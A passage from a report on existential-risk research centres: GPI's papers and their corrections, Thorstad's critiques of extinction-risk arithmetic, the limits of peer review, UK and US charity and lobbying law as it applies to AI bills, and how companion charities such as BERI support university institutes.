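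The publisher's proof also swaps two graphs that were in the right order in the working paper, so the text describes one graph and directs readers to the other. The reviewers may have caught other problems, but their reports are private. The only documented correction to the substance of the argument appeared on the forum.

Formal publication gave other philosophers a fixed version to respond to. In 2024, about five years after the original post, Mogensen published a reply in the journal *Analysis* arguing that MacAskill's definition of influence was ambiguous.

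### Six years for one paper

GPI also released the first version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in September 2019. They argued that the effects of an action on the very distant future are usually the most important thing about it. They marked the paper as work in progress.

Greaves and MacAskill miscalculated how discounting would affect their argument. They wanted to show that the argument would fail if well-being counted for 1% less with each year of delay, and wrote that everything after the first 100 years would then be worth about a third as much as those 100 years. The correct figure is nearly 60%. They had probably calculated the later period's share of the total, which is 37%. The mistake made discounting look more damaging to their case than it is.

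Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people evaluating actions can often "simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, at least to begin with. A critic's 2020 blog post, *against longtermism*, presented this as advice to ignore the near future altogether. That was unfair, since their paper allowed near-term effects to break ties, but the wording was easy to misread.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) rewrote much of *The case for strong longtermism*. They removed the offending phrase from the definition and stressed that they were making "only comparative claims", so benefits in the near future could still be large. They also dropped the section with the faulty calculation and narrowed the paper's scope from "a wide class" of decisions to only the most important ones, such as how a society should spend its money.

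The new version also set a clearer test. Spending about $4,000 on malaria nets saves one life, so $100 saves 0.025 lives, and a project to help the distant future has to do much better than that. Greaves and MacAskill added a mathematical proof and sections on two serious objections, that nobody can predict effects so far ahead and that the argument relies on tiny chances of enormous benefits. It isn't clear which changes came from reviewers, seminar audiences or readers online, but *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)* shows that forum readers were going through the paper closely.

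The paper took another four years to appear in a book, *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published on 2 September 2025, about a month after GPI closed. The contributors had expected it much sooner. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett asked readers to cite their chapter as a 2023 publication. Such a delay matters less to a senior professor than to a researcher on a two-year contract, who may need the publication to get the next job.

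Greaves was also one of the book's three editors, alongside Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, according to the library record. Academics often contribute to books they edit, and the press would normally ask outside experts to read the manuscript. But publication is weaker evidence of independent approval when an author is also an editor. Having Thorstad as a co-editor helped, because he is one of the sharpest critics of arguments like hers.

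### What Thorstad found in the arithmetic

Thorstad worked at GPI, and his articles show what journals can contribute to this field. "High Risk, Low Reward" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023) challenges the idea that a high risk of extinction makes preventing it enormously valuable.

If each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating the risk for this century only would raise the average to five. If every century humanity survives is equally valuable, the extra century would be worth a great deal, but far less than the trillions of lives that longtermists often mention.

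The result doesn't depend on the 20%. If *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk in each, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, whatever *r* is. Halving a high risk is worth the same as halving a low one, because a higher risk also means a shorter future to protect. Preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. MacAskill makes a similar point in his chapter, but Thorstad examined the usual arguments for expecting such a fall and found them weak.

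In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" (*Ethics*, 2024), Thorstad identified three common errors. Writers treat a small reduction in risk over all of future time as if it were easy to achieve, forget that humanity might die out from some other cause, and assume future populations will be as large as the planet can support.

These problems were also raised outside journals. Ord had included a similar model in an appendix to *The Precipice*, and Thorstad also criticizes longtermism on his blog. But an article in *Ethics* helps a philosopher's career more than many forum comments do, so Thorstad had a reason to work out the objections in full for a journal. He did this while working at an institute partly funded by Open Philanthropy, which is some evidence against the fears that Cremer and Kemp's colleagues had about criticizing the field.

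### The case against journals

Journals can also preserve work after a center closes. FHI's archive separately lists 13 papers that were unavailable elsewhere or very hard to find. Publication in a journal would have kept them in libraries. A center that prefers to publish its own reports should at least deposit copies with a library.

The strongest complaint about peer review in this field is that few people are qualified to do it. A reviewer of a paper on races between AI developers should understand both game theory and AI, and many people who understand both are the author's friends, rivals or former colleagues. Mogensen and Thorstad both worked at the institute whose arguments they criticized. MacAskill admitted that "external" critics had not yet examined the main arguments in much depth. An editor can recruit reviewers from a neighboring subject, but they may check only the part they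 understand.

Reviewers may also reject unfamiliar subjects too readily. The early derision of FHI's topics makes this plausible, but it is hard to measure because nobody has published a list of rejected papers. FHI also chose not to submit some of its reports, so their absence from journals doesn't show that reviewers were hostile.

Even well-qualified reviewers disagree a lot. In 2014 NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with similar results. Reviewers can also favor famous institutions. Acceptance by a selective conference or journal is therefore some evidence of quality, but a single rejection is only weak evidence against a paper.

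### Attempts to improve review

Some researchers have tried to get expert criticism without the long wait for journal review. The Unjournal, a nonprofit, pays experts to evaluate working papers and publishes their evaluations. It doesn't publish the papers, so authors can still send them to a journal.

Open Philanthropy tried something similar with a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, one of its researchers, on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It asked a range of people to review the report and published their responses. Their estimates of the risk ran from 0.00002%, from Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An ordinary journal would have used these reviews to accept or reject the report, whereas publishing them let readers see how much informed people disagreed, and why.

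ICLR, the machine-learning conference, also posts its reviews online, which lets outsiders judge whether a reviewer understood the paper. But criticizing a paper publicly can be uncomfortable for a junior researcher who may later need a job from its author. Anonymity helps, though readers then can't tell what expertise or grudges a reviewer has.

New journals are hard to sustain. *Distill*, launched in 2017, published interactive articles on machine learning, including research on the inner workings of neural networks. Its editors gave authors far more help than most journals do. They paused it in 2021, partly because they had burned out and partly because they doubted that researchers still needed a journal when they could publish similar work on their own websites.

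LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reconsider posts that are at least a year old and vote on the best. The delay gives people time to notice mistakes and reduces the advantage of a fashionable subject, but most of the voters still belong to the same community. Ordinary forum scores measure popularity more than accuracy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, "“Hinge of History” Refuted", dated 1 April 2021 and apparently a joke, has 174 points, while a serious attempt to estimate how long philanthropists should wait before spending their money has 81.

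AI-written text is now a problem for all these systems. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting such text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were entirely AI-written, compared with about 1% of the papers. Detection software makes mistakes, and Pangram benefits when people worry about AI-written text. But if the figures are even roughly right, such text was a bigger problem in that conference's reviews than in its papers.

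In October 2025, because of the number of mass-produced papers it was receiving, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review at a journal or conference. Position papers are a common way to argue about AI risk, so an independent researcher without a publication record may now find it harder to get one noticed. A center can still post such a paper on its own website, but readers then have to rely on the center's reputation for checking its work. The center could make that reputation easier to judge by paying two critics from outside its circle to review each major report and publishing their comments with it.

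## What charity law lets researchers say about policy

Many reports from existential-risk centers recommend new laws or changes in government policy. The centers usually belong to charities, either universities or independent nonprofits, and both Britain and the United States restrict charities' political work. Researchers may still have more freedom than they think. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has found that some charities censor themselves unnecessarily.

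### The rules in England and Wales

A charity's purposes must all be charitable, such as advancing education or saving lives. Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, a charity may try to change the law to serve such a purpose, but changing the law can't be the purpose itself. The commission reasons that neither it nor the courts can judge whether a new law would benefit the public.

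The Charity Commission would reject a group that existed only to stop a new runway, but it could accept an environmental group that opposed the runway as part of wider work. By the same reasoning, a founder couldn't register a charity whose only aim was to get Parliament to ban superhuman AI, but a charity that worked in several ways to save lives in disasters could campaign for the ban.

The commission defines "political activity" as any attempt to change the law, or the policies and decisions of public bodies, in Britain or abroad. The United Nations counts as a public body, but a private company doesn't. A charity can therefore urge an AI company to delay a new model without engaging in political activity, although the campaign must still serve the charity's purposes.

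A charity may spend all its money on political activity for a while, but political activity can't be the only thing it ever does. The commission gives the example of a charity that preserves a village and puts all its resources into fighting a large development nearby.

Charities may not support a political party or candidate, so a charity's chief executive can't use that title to sign a newspaper letter endorsing a candidate. Charities can back a policy that a party also supports, brief members of Parliament on a bill, and ask supporters to write to them. But a charity that always deals with the same party may cast doubt on its neutrality, according to the Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities*.

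The commission usually responds to mistakes with advice. In one case, a youth charity helped pay for an advertisement for an anti-war demonstration. The commission decided that the war had too little to do with the charity's purpose, but took no further action once the trustees accepted this and gave assurances. Trustees who deliberately misuse a lot of their charity's money for politics may have to repay it.

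### How the rules reach universities

More than 100 universities and colleges are "exempt charities", which must obey charity law but don't register with the Charity Commission, according to the Commission's *Educational charities must behave charitably* (2019). In England their main regulator is the Office for Students. *Regulatory advice 5* (2018), published by the Office for Students, explains that the Office can't investigate breaches of charity law itself. It refers them to the Charity Commission, which can open an inquiry into an exempt university only if the Office for Students asks for one. The Commission doesn't need another regulator's request to open an inquiry into an independent charity.

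A university and an independent center may also have different purposes. A university exists mainly for education and research, and a report on AI law fits those purposes easily. It might struggle to explain how paying for advertisements urging Parliament to pass the law advanced education. An independent center can adopt a broader purpose when it is founded, such as saving lives, which would make that campaign easier to justify.

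Electoral law adds rules on spending before a general election. Under the Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023) code, an organization must notify the Commission before it spends more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning across the UK. The rules cover public activities, such as rallies and published material, that a reasonable person would regard as intended to influence how people vote. They apply for the 365 days up to polling day, even if the government calls the election only a few weeks ahead.

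Suppose a center spends £15,000 on leaflets that grade each party's AI policy a month before an election. It would probably have to notify the Electoral Commission, and the leaflets might also breach the charity rules on neutrality. A technical report that doesn't mention parties or voting would be very unlikely to count as regulated campaigning, however much it cost. Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non-party campaigners* quotes the commission's view that the campaigning rules will rarely apply to charities that follow charity law.

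### The rules in the United States

Most American research nonprofits and private universities are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. They may lobby, but lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of what they do. Congress never said what share is substantial, so a cautious board may allow hardly any.

Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation. The IRS, the US tax authority, counts both introduced bills and specific proposals that the organization supports or opposes. Advising a government agency about its own rules is not lobbying. In early December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force told AI developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. A researcher at an American charity could press the SI Force to change the deadline without using the charity's lobbying allowance.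 In England the same request would count as political activity.

Charities that want a clearer limit can file a one-page form to choose the expenditure test, known as the 501(h) election. The limit then depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable work. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* page and a guide by Political Law Briefing (2026) give the rates: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of anything above that. A nonprofit that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend this much on lobbying:

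$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

The nonprofit can spend the whole $250,000 on speaking to legislators directly, but at most a quarter of it, or $62,500, on "grassroots" lobbying, which means asking the public to contact legislators.

A charity that goes over its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. If the nonprofit spent $350,000 on lobbying in one year, it would owe $25,000. It would lose its tax exemption only if its lobbying over four years averaged more than $375,000 a year, which is 150% of its limit. The same rule applies to grassroots lobbying, where the threshold would be $93,750 a year.

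The election suits small charities much better than large ones because no charity's lobbying limit can exceed $1 million. A charity reaches that maximum once its total spending is $17 million a year. The small nonprofit can spend 12.5% of its budget on lobbying, but a university that spends $2 billion a year can spend only 0.05%. The university could probably lobby on a larger scale under the ordinary test without its lobbying counting as substantial, so it has little reason to choose the fixed limits, and a center inside it can't choose them for itself.

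### Writing about the AI bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on the most advanced AI systems that members of Congress had proposed by 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up independent evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast the systems' capabilities grow.

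The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Its sponsors had released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A center's support for a draft may still count as lobbying, because the IRS definition covers specific proposals as well as introduced bills.

Suppose an American researcher studies whether officials could measure the growth of AI capabilities well enough to enforce the SAFE AI Act's limits. The table shows what the researcher could do with the results under federal tax law if the nonprofit has chosen the fixed limits and the university hasn't.

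| Action | University employee, for the university | Nonprofit employee, for the nonprofit | Either employee, privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testify after a committee's written request | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publish a nonpartisan analysis of the bills | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sign an open letter asking Congress to pass a bill | Limited: lobbying can't be a substantial part of the university's work | Limited: the cost counts toward the $250,000 | Allowed |
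| Tell people to vote for candidates who support the bill | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Donate to a candidate's campaign | Barred | Barred | Allowed within campaign-finance limits |

Tax law doesn't count a witness's technical advice to a congressional committee as lobbying if the committee asked for it in writing, even if the witness says what Congress should do. The exemption doesn't cover unsolicited opinions or help requested by a single member. A witness invited only informally should ask the committee's staff for a written request.

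A nonpartisan analysis can also reach a firm conclusion. The researcher could argue that the SAFE AI Act is the best of the three bills, as long as the report gives readers enough facts, including inconvenient ones, to make up their own minds. The report should discuss the strongest reasons to prefer the other bills and be distributed to people on both sides. But the exemption doesn't cover a report that tells readers to call their senators.

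An open letter usually leaves out most of the evidence against its request, so it is more likely to count as lobbying. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The letter didn't mention a bill, but its requests were specific enough that a cautious lawyer would probably treat it as lobbying.

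No university signed that letter. Three of the organizations that signed it have "Action" in their names, which often means that a charity's founders set up a separate group so they can lobby more. Five people signed as individuals, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

A letter like this uses little of a nonprofit's lobbying allowance. If a researcher costs $1,000 a day and spends ten days on it, the nonprofit has used $10,000, or 4% of its $250,000 allowance. If the letter instead asked the public to call their senators, the same $10,000 would also use 16% of the smaller grassroots allowance.

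The last column of the table applies only if researchers act privately, using their own time and money and making clear that any job title is there only to identify them. Their employer can't reimburse a campaign donation. US law also bars foreign nationals who aren't permanent residents from donating to candidates, even with their own money.

A researcher at an English university or charity could analyze the same bills. The Charity Commission lets charities support changes to foreign laws on the same terms as changes to British ones, so the work would have to serve the charity's purposes. But an organization that existed mainly to get Congress to pass the SAFE AI Act couldn't be an English charity.

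### University policy and neutrality

University policies can be stricter than the law. A university might require staff to get permission before they contact Congress on its behalf, or tell them not to use its letterhead for personal opinions. It could discipline a researcher who ignores such a policy, even if the researcher hasn't broken any charity law. Researchers who are told they can't sign a letter should ask whether a law or a university policy prevents it, and whether they could sign as individuals.

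Some universities have also adopted institutional neutrality, meaning they don't take official positions on political questions unless those questions affect their own work. The best-known version comes from a 1967 University of Chicago committee, which argued that universities should host critics but leave the criticism to individual professors and students. Harvard announced a similar policy on official statements in 2024. Under these policies, a university would not endorse the SAFE AI Act, so that its professors could argue for or against it without contradicting their employer.

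It can be unclear whether a research center speaks for its university or only for its own researchers. If a center's director signs a letter in the center's name, readers may think the university agrees, so some universities extend their neutrality policies to departments and centers. The center's researchers could still sign the letter under their own names, which would tell readers almost as much about what its experts believe.

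English universities may face more questions about neutrality. In *The tone has changed on free speech, but the architecture hasn't* (September 2026), Dickinson discusses neutrality as one of the issues in an Office for Students consultation on universities' free-speech obligations.

### Protection for unpopular opinions

Academics in England have had stronger legal protection since new free-speech duties came into force on 1 August 2025, according to the Department for Education's *Free speech rules to protect academic freedom come into force* (2025). The law protects their freedom, as defined in the Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 24*, to question received wisdom and express "controversial or unpopular opinions" without risking their jobs, privileges or chances of promotion.

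Since September 2026, university staff, applicants for academic posts and visiting speakers have been able to complain to the Office for Students under its scheme rules (Office for Students, 2026). The university first gets 90 days to investigate.

If a Cambridge researcher called for a halt to advanced AI development while the university was asking an AI company for a donation, the university might be embarrassed but would struggle to justify punishing the researcher. According to Bates Wells' *OfS revises freedom of speech guidance following Sussex v OfS* (2026), the regulator considers reputational damage irrelevant when deciding whether a university should have protected lawful speech.

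Bates Wells, a law firm, points out that this fits badly with charity law. The Office for Students also treats a university's "aims or values" as irrelevant, but charity trustees have a fundamental duty to pursue their charity's aims, and the Charity Commission expects them to consider reputation as well. The revised guidance accepts that charity law can be relevant to trustees' decisions but gives them little help when the two sets of rules conflict.

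In 2025 the regulator fined the University of Sussex £585,000 over free speech. The High Court overturned the fine in April 2026, finding that the regulator had misunderstood which speech the law protects and that bias had affected its decision. Universities may now be more willing to challenge the regulator.

The new duties may give the least protection to researchers on short contracts, who need it most. A researcher whose two-year contract runs out after a controversial article will find it much harder to prove a grievance than a professor who loses a permanent job, because the researcher has to show that the university would otherwise have renewed the contract. The duties also don't oblige a university to keep funding a center or to let it use the university's name in a campaign.

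A researcher at an independent nonprofit doesn't get this protection, because the duties apply to universities and colleges. A nonprofit's director could tell staff not to criticize an AI company that might fund them. Employment law would still protect the staff from some unfair treatment, but they couldn't use the complaints scheme.

### Would leaving free a center to campaign?

A center that left its university to become an independent charity would still face legal limits on campaigning, although some researchers believe it could campaign freely. In England, a charity can't exist to change the law or support a party, and the Charity Commission could investigate the center directly. In the United States, a charity can't support candidates.

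American law may even give a university center more room to lobby than an independent nonprofit. Spending $250,000 a year on lobbying would put the nonprofit in the earlier example at its limit. At a university that spends $2 billion a year, the same amount is one dollar in every 8,000, which would hardly count as a substantial part of the university's activities unless the rest of the university also lobbied heavily.

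The center would probably struggle to get the university's permission, though. The university officials who deal with Congress have other priorities, such as research grants and student visas, and may not want to annoy a senator over an AI bill. The federal government's freeze on Harvard's grants in 2025 gave them another reason for caution. An independent nonprofit's board only has to consider its own organization's interests, so it could approve the same campaign at its next meeting.

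Leaving a university therefore mainly changes who interprets the rules, and a nonprofit's board may be cautious too. If the board misjudges the limits badly enough to lose the tax exemption, the nonprofit may not survive. Donors can also restrict it. According to the IRS, private foundations face separate taxes on lobbying, so a foundation may forbid a center to use its grant to lobby.

A center that wants to campaign without these limits needs an organization that isn't a charity. In the United States, a "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit. It can also do some election campaigning if that isn't its main activity (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Unlike gifts to a charity, gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. In England, founders can set up a nonprofit company without charitable status.

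The founders could set up such a group while the center stayed at its university. They would have to keep the group's money and staff time separate from the center's, and the university would probably refuse to lend the group its name. But the center could keep its students and its academic reputation, and its researchers wouldn't have to write every paper as an argument for a bill.

### Was FHI's policy work activism?

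After FHI closed, one online critic sympathized with Oxford because they thought the line between research and activism at FHI had blurred. The critic cited FHI's proposal for a British biosecurity institute and thought the proposal didn't belong in a university even if its conclusion was right.

Another commenter replied that social scientists routinely recommend policies, often more controversial ones, and doubted that this proposal would have worried Oxford. The reply is convincing on the law. Proposing a new public body is political activity under the Charity Commission's definition, but universities can publish such proposals as part of their research. FHI also clearly did more than try to change government policy, since it published a great deal of philosophy and technical work. There is no evidence that Oxford objected to the proposal.

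Work that charity law permits can still be poor scholarship. A critic could reasonably worry that people who join an institute to prevent human extinction will favor any policy that promises to help. But cancer researchers also want to prevent deaths, and few people would call their work activism for that reason. The difference between scholarship and activism is whether the researchers would publish a result that hurt their cause.

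A center could face that choice over the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and AI systems might be far more capable by then. If the center's researchers concluded that the bill would come too late to do much good, they should publish that conclusion before Congress votes, even if they had hoped to support the bill. An activist might reasonably wait until after the vote to say so.

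## Pairing a university institute with an outside charity

A center can stay in its university and still avoid some of the slower procedures by asking a companion charity to do part of the work. The charity can raise money, pay assistants, buy equipment and run events under its own rules, which are usually much simpler, though it can't award degrees or appoint anyone to a university post.

### How the two divide the work

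Suppose a center decides in March to hold a workshop for 40 people in May, and also needs a programmer for three months. Its researchers stay on the university's payroll and put the university's name on their papers. A donor makes two gifts, one to the university for salaries and one to the charity for everything else. The center's director agrees on a budget with the charity, which then books the venue, signs a contract with the programmer and pays the bills. The gift to the charity never enters the university's accounts, so the faculty's finance staff have nothing to process and the university charges no overhead on it. However, someone also has to pay the charity's own running costs.

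According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $380,800 in 2025 to support a summer research fellowship for students. One was for the University of Chicago and the other was for a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). The wiki lists $245,000 under the university, which would leave about $136,000 for BERI.

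A charity speeds up the work that supports researchers more than it speeds up hiring. In the 28-week schedule for a project on AI agents, a charity could have bought computing power and paid a contractor to start building the tests within a month or two, but the university's new researcher would not have arrived any sooner.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

BERI does this kind of work for dozens of university groups at once. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

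One of BERI's first partners was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. In a grant proposal, BERI (2017) described two early jobs for the group. It hired an event coordinator for a conference that the group arranged at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff weren't available. BERI's web developer also took over the group's website from a student, and usually made changes on the day somebody asked for them. BERI didn't say how quickly it handled hiring or purchases, which would presumably take longer.

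BERI also wanted to offer engineers, illustrators and people to format papers. It would try out most of them on a small project first, typically for two months. It argued that some useful jobs don't suit academics. A doctoral student needs publications and gains little from spending a month making code easy for others to use, but a programmer who wants to work in industry can show that code to employers.

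By 2023 BERI was offering university researchers free equipment, software, food and travel through an Uber account, and help from experts it hired. Both groups and individual academics could apply. In January 2024 it was working with 37 university groups and had two full-time core staff, up from one a year earlier.

BERI is still active. Its 2026 home page gives a total of more than 150 groups and projects since 2017, though the same page also gives a count of 115. BERI has spent over $33 million on its programs in that time, or roughly $3.7 million a year. It now also acts as a fiscal sponsor, employing staff and holding money for projects that have no legal entity of their own.

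The best evidence that BERI helps is a survey that BERI itself ran in January 2022. BERI wrote to 58 people from its 14 university collaborations, favoring those it had helped recently, and 28 answered. On average, respondents thought 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and another 54% would have taken longer or needed more of their own effort. Only one thought BERI had slowed any project down.

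People who like a free service are more likely to answer its survey, so these figures are probably too high. But even if BERI had made no difference to the 30 people who didn't answer, about 17% of projects would still have depended on it. That is a good result for an organization that seems to have had one full-time employee at the time.

BERI relies heavily on a few donors. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. These donors also fund many of the centers BERI helps, so partnering with BERI doesn't necessarily make a center less dependent on them. If Tallinn and Open Philanthropy both stopped giving, some centers could lose their researchers' salaries and BERI's help in the same year.

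### What to settle with the host

Pairing can leave the two organizations unsure who is responsible for what. A founder should settle this with the university before the charity spends any money.

Double employment is an obvious example. A charity may want to pay a university researcher for one day a week. At Oxford the researcher would need permission, and if a grant already covers all of the researcher's time, the charity would be paying for a day that another funder had already paid for. The two employers also need to agree on who owns any code written that day. An assistant who works only for the charity may still take daily instructions from a professor at the university. If the professor bullies the assistant, both organizations need to know which of them should handle the complaint.

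Confidentiality agreements may not cover everyone either. If an AI company lets a center test an unreleased model, the university will probably promise that its own employees will keep the details secret, but the charity's programmer would need a separate agreement. In Britain, people can also use freedom of information law to request a university's emails, but generally not a charity's. A suspicious host might think the center was moving awkward discussions to the charity's accounts to avoid these requests.

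If a guest falls down the stairs at a workshop the charity organizes in a university building, each side's insurer may argue that the other should pay. The invitation should name the organizer, and both sides should check their policies beforehand. They should also decide who owns the equipment, because a university may refuse to insure or repair a laptop it didn't buy.

The university will want a say in how the charity uses the university's name, because donors could easily believe they were giving to Oxford when they were giving to a small charity that Oxford didn't control. A scandal at the charity could also embarrass the university. Effective Ventures, which received some of GPI's grants, had to return FTX money.

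The host may also object to the arrangement itself. BERI advertised services that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Researchers will find that attractive, but an administrator may wonder which rules the charity is helping them avoid. Some of those rules protect people, such as the requirements for job advertisements and interview panels, which make it harder for a director to hire a friend. BERI's trials can start quickly partly because it doesn't have to follow those requirements.

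In a forum post, a BERI writer considered whether existential-risk researchers run into more obstacles than other academics because they make stranger requests, but thought this unlikely. If the writer is right, researchers in other subjects face the same delays, and they may resent a neighboring center that can pay to avoid them.

But hosts don't always mind. An administrator at Berkeley wrote in support of BERI's 2017 proposal, praising its help with the conference and suggesting it could fill more gaps outside office hours. A center can encourage this attitude by telling the head of department in advance what the charity will do and sending a yearly list of what the charity paid for. It should also leave anything that affects students or research participants to the university.

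### How GPI fitted in at Oxford

Like FHI, GPI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but it received part of its funding through a charity. It began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*.

Open Philanthropy's grants reached GPI by several routes. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* describes an early grant that went through Americans for Oxford, a charity that passes American donations to the university. Open Philanthropy gave more general support in August 2022. From February 2023 it sent money for operating costs through Effective Ventures, and it later used both Effective Ventures and Oxford.

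| Grant | Amount | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Early grant, over five years | £2,410,953 | Americans for Oxford |
| August 2022, over two years | £2,005,206 | Not stated |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | Effective Ventures |
| Two later grants | £2,395,000 | Effective Ventures and Oxford |

These grants total almost £8.9 million, not counting a further one from June 2021. GPI also had other donors. Eva Vivalt, its last permanent director, said its funding was never as concentrated as it appeared from Open Philanthropy's public list of grants.

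GPI's staff worked in philosophy, economics and, later, psychology, all subjects that Oxford already taught. Vivalt was an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. When she became director, she named colleagues who were on leave from Exeter or visiting from Warwick Business School, and planned more help for young researchers who wanted academic careers. A faculty official could judge such people by the posts they already held, which was much harder with some of FHI's staff.

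The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also worked hard to publish in journals. Its closing page lists 27 papers under decision theory and related ethics, of which 19 had appeared in journals or were about to, five of them in *Noûs*, a leading philosophy journal. The page's full list of papers includes a few by outsiders who used GPI's working paper series. GPI held 20 academic workshops and named its public lectures after two eminent Oxford scholars, the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. Its pre-doctoral program placed economists at universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

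Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", meaning that other academics could easily see what it was for.

### Hiring during FHI's freeze

GPI kept recruiting after the freeze stopped most of FHI's hiring. A researcher who joined FHI in October 2021 found this striking because the two institutes belonged to the same faculty, used the same offices and shared some funders.

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that GPI was getting around the faculty by hiring through the Forethought Foundation, a charity that worked closely with it. The FHI researcher replied that, as far as they knew, most or all of GPI's staff were university employees. If so, GPI could hire because the faculty was approving its appointments, not because it had a companion charity.

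GPI's conventional research probably helped, but GPI also made fewer demands on the faculty's administrators. Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift to FHI was worth up to £4.4 million a year, while its August 2022 grant to GPI was worth £1 million a year, and Effective Ventures handled some of the money for operating costs. With only two institutes to compare, we can't tell how much of the difference came from GPI's research, its size or its use of a charity.

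GPI's experience counts against the idea that hostility to effective altruism caused the freeze. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had "a weird beef" with the movement, apparently because of personal grudges. But GPI also had close ties to the movement, and the faculty still let it hire.

FHI also tried to work with outside charities. BERI was planning a few small projects with FHI in 2017, and FHI had a companion charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation. It isn't clear how much the foundation achieved. Even a well-funded charity could not have renewed an Oxford researcher's contract during the freeze. It could have hired the researcher directly, but the researcher would have lost the Oxford post, which many of FHI's staff valued.

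Jan Kulveit's pandemic forecasts needed outside engineers. A charity could have helped more with this, but the funder hadn't vetted the one he tried to use. GPI had an advantage because its main funder was already paying Effective Ventures. A center that wants to use a charity in emergencies should therefore put a small, routine grant through it beforehand, so that its funders have already vetted it.

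### Sharing Trajan House

After the worst of the pandemic, FHI moved into Trajan House, an office building on the outskirts of Oxford that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several similar nonprofits. Sharing a building lets a university center and its allied charities meet every day without merging their payrolls or accounts.

But the university's rules still applied to its employees, including a rule that kept them out of the nap room. When FHI closed, university staff told the other residents not to use FHI's empty room. These were small annoyances, but they show why organizations should agree, before moving in together, which rules apply to which rooms and what happens to the space if one of them closes.

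Ough suggests that moving in with the charities may not have helped FHI's relations with Oxford. The move can't have caused the freeze, which had already begun. GPI used the same offices and could still hire, so sharing offices with the charities was evidently not a serious problem for the faculty on its own.

### Why GPI closed

GPI's closing page gives no reason for the closure in July 2025, and no public explanation from Oxford or from GPI's funders or directors has been found.

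Vivalt had already resigned for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales was due to take over as acting director. In a forum discussion about GPI's plans, Vivalt said that money was harder to raise than before, but that people were exaggerating the effect on GPI. For example, she said GPI had decided to run a fellowship for doctoral students less often mainly because it took up so much of its researchers' time. She also saw it as a sign of success that academics at other universities were now doing most of the research in GPI's field. She wrote this before GPI closed, so her comments should not be read as an explanation of the closure.

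GPI seems to have had much better relations with the faculty than FHI did, probably partly because it fit in with academic norms. But GPI lasted only seven years, while FHI lasted almost 19 despite its quarrels. A founder who follows the university's customs may find it easier to hire people next year, but can't assume that the university will still want the center in ten years or that donors will still fund it.

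A companion charity can't keep a university institute open. If the institute closes, the charity can keep its website online and go on employing the charity's own staff, but it can offer the researchers new jobs only if it has enough money and its rules allow it. One person in BERI's survey lost BERI's support after leaving an organization and had to find help elsewhere. BERI's fiscal sponsorship, which doesn't require groups to belong to a university, could now solve that problem for some of them.

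The researchers may find it easier to move if they have conventional academic records. Andreas Mogensen, who published many of GPI's philosophy papers, now leads a new Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics (LSE). LSE says the group studies how people and institutions should allocate their resources, a subject close to GPI's.

The new group belongs to an existing center for the philosophy of science. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertised two posts, each funded for four years. Applicants needed a doctorate, or nearly one, in philosophy or another relevant subject, and evidence that they could publish in top journals, so people who had trained at GPI would have been strong candidates. But they would have had to wait, because the posts would ideally start in September 2027, more than two years after GPI closed.

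## Running a center as an independent nonprofit

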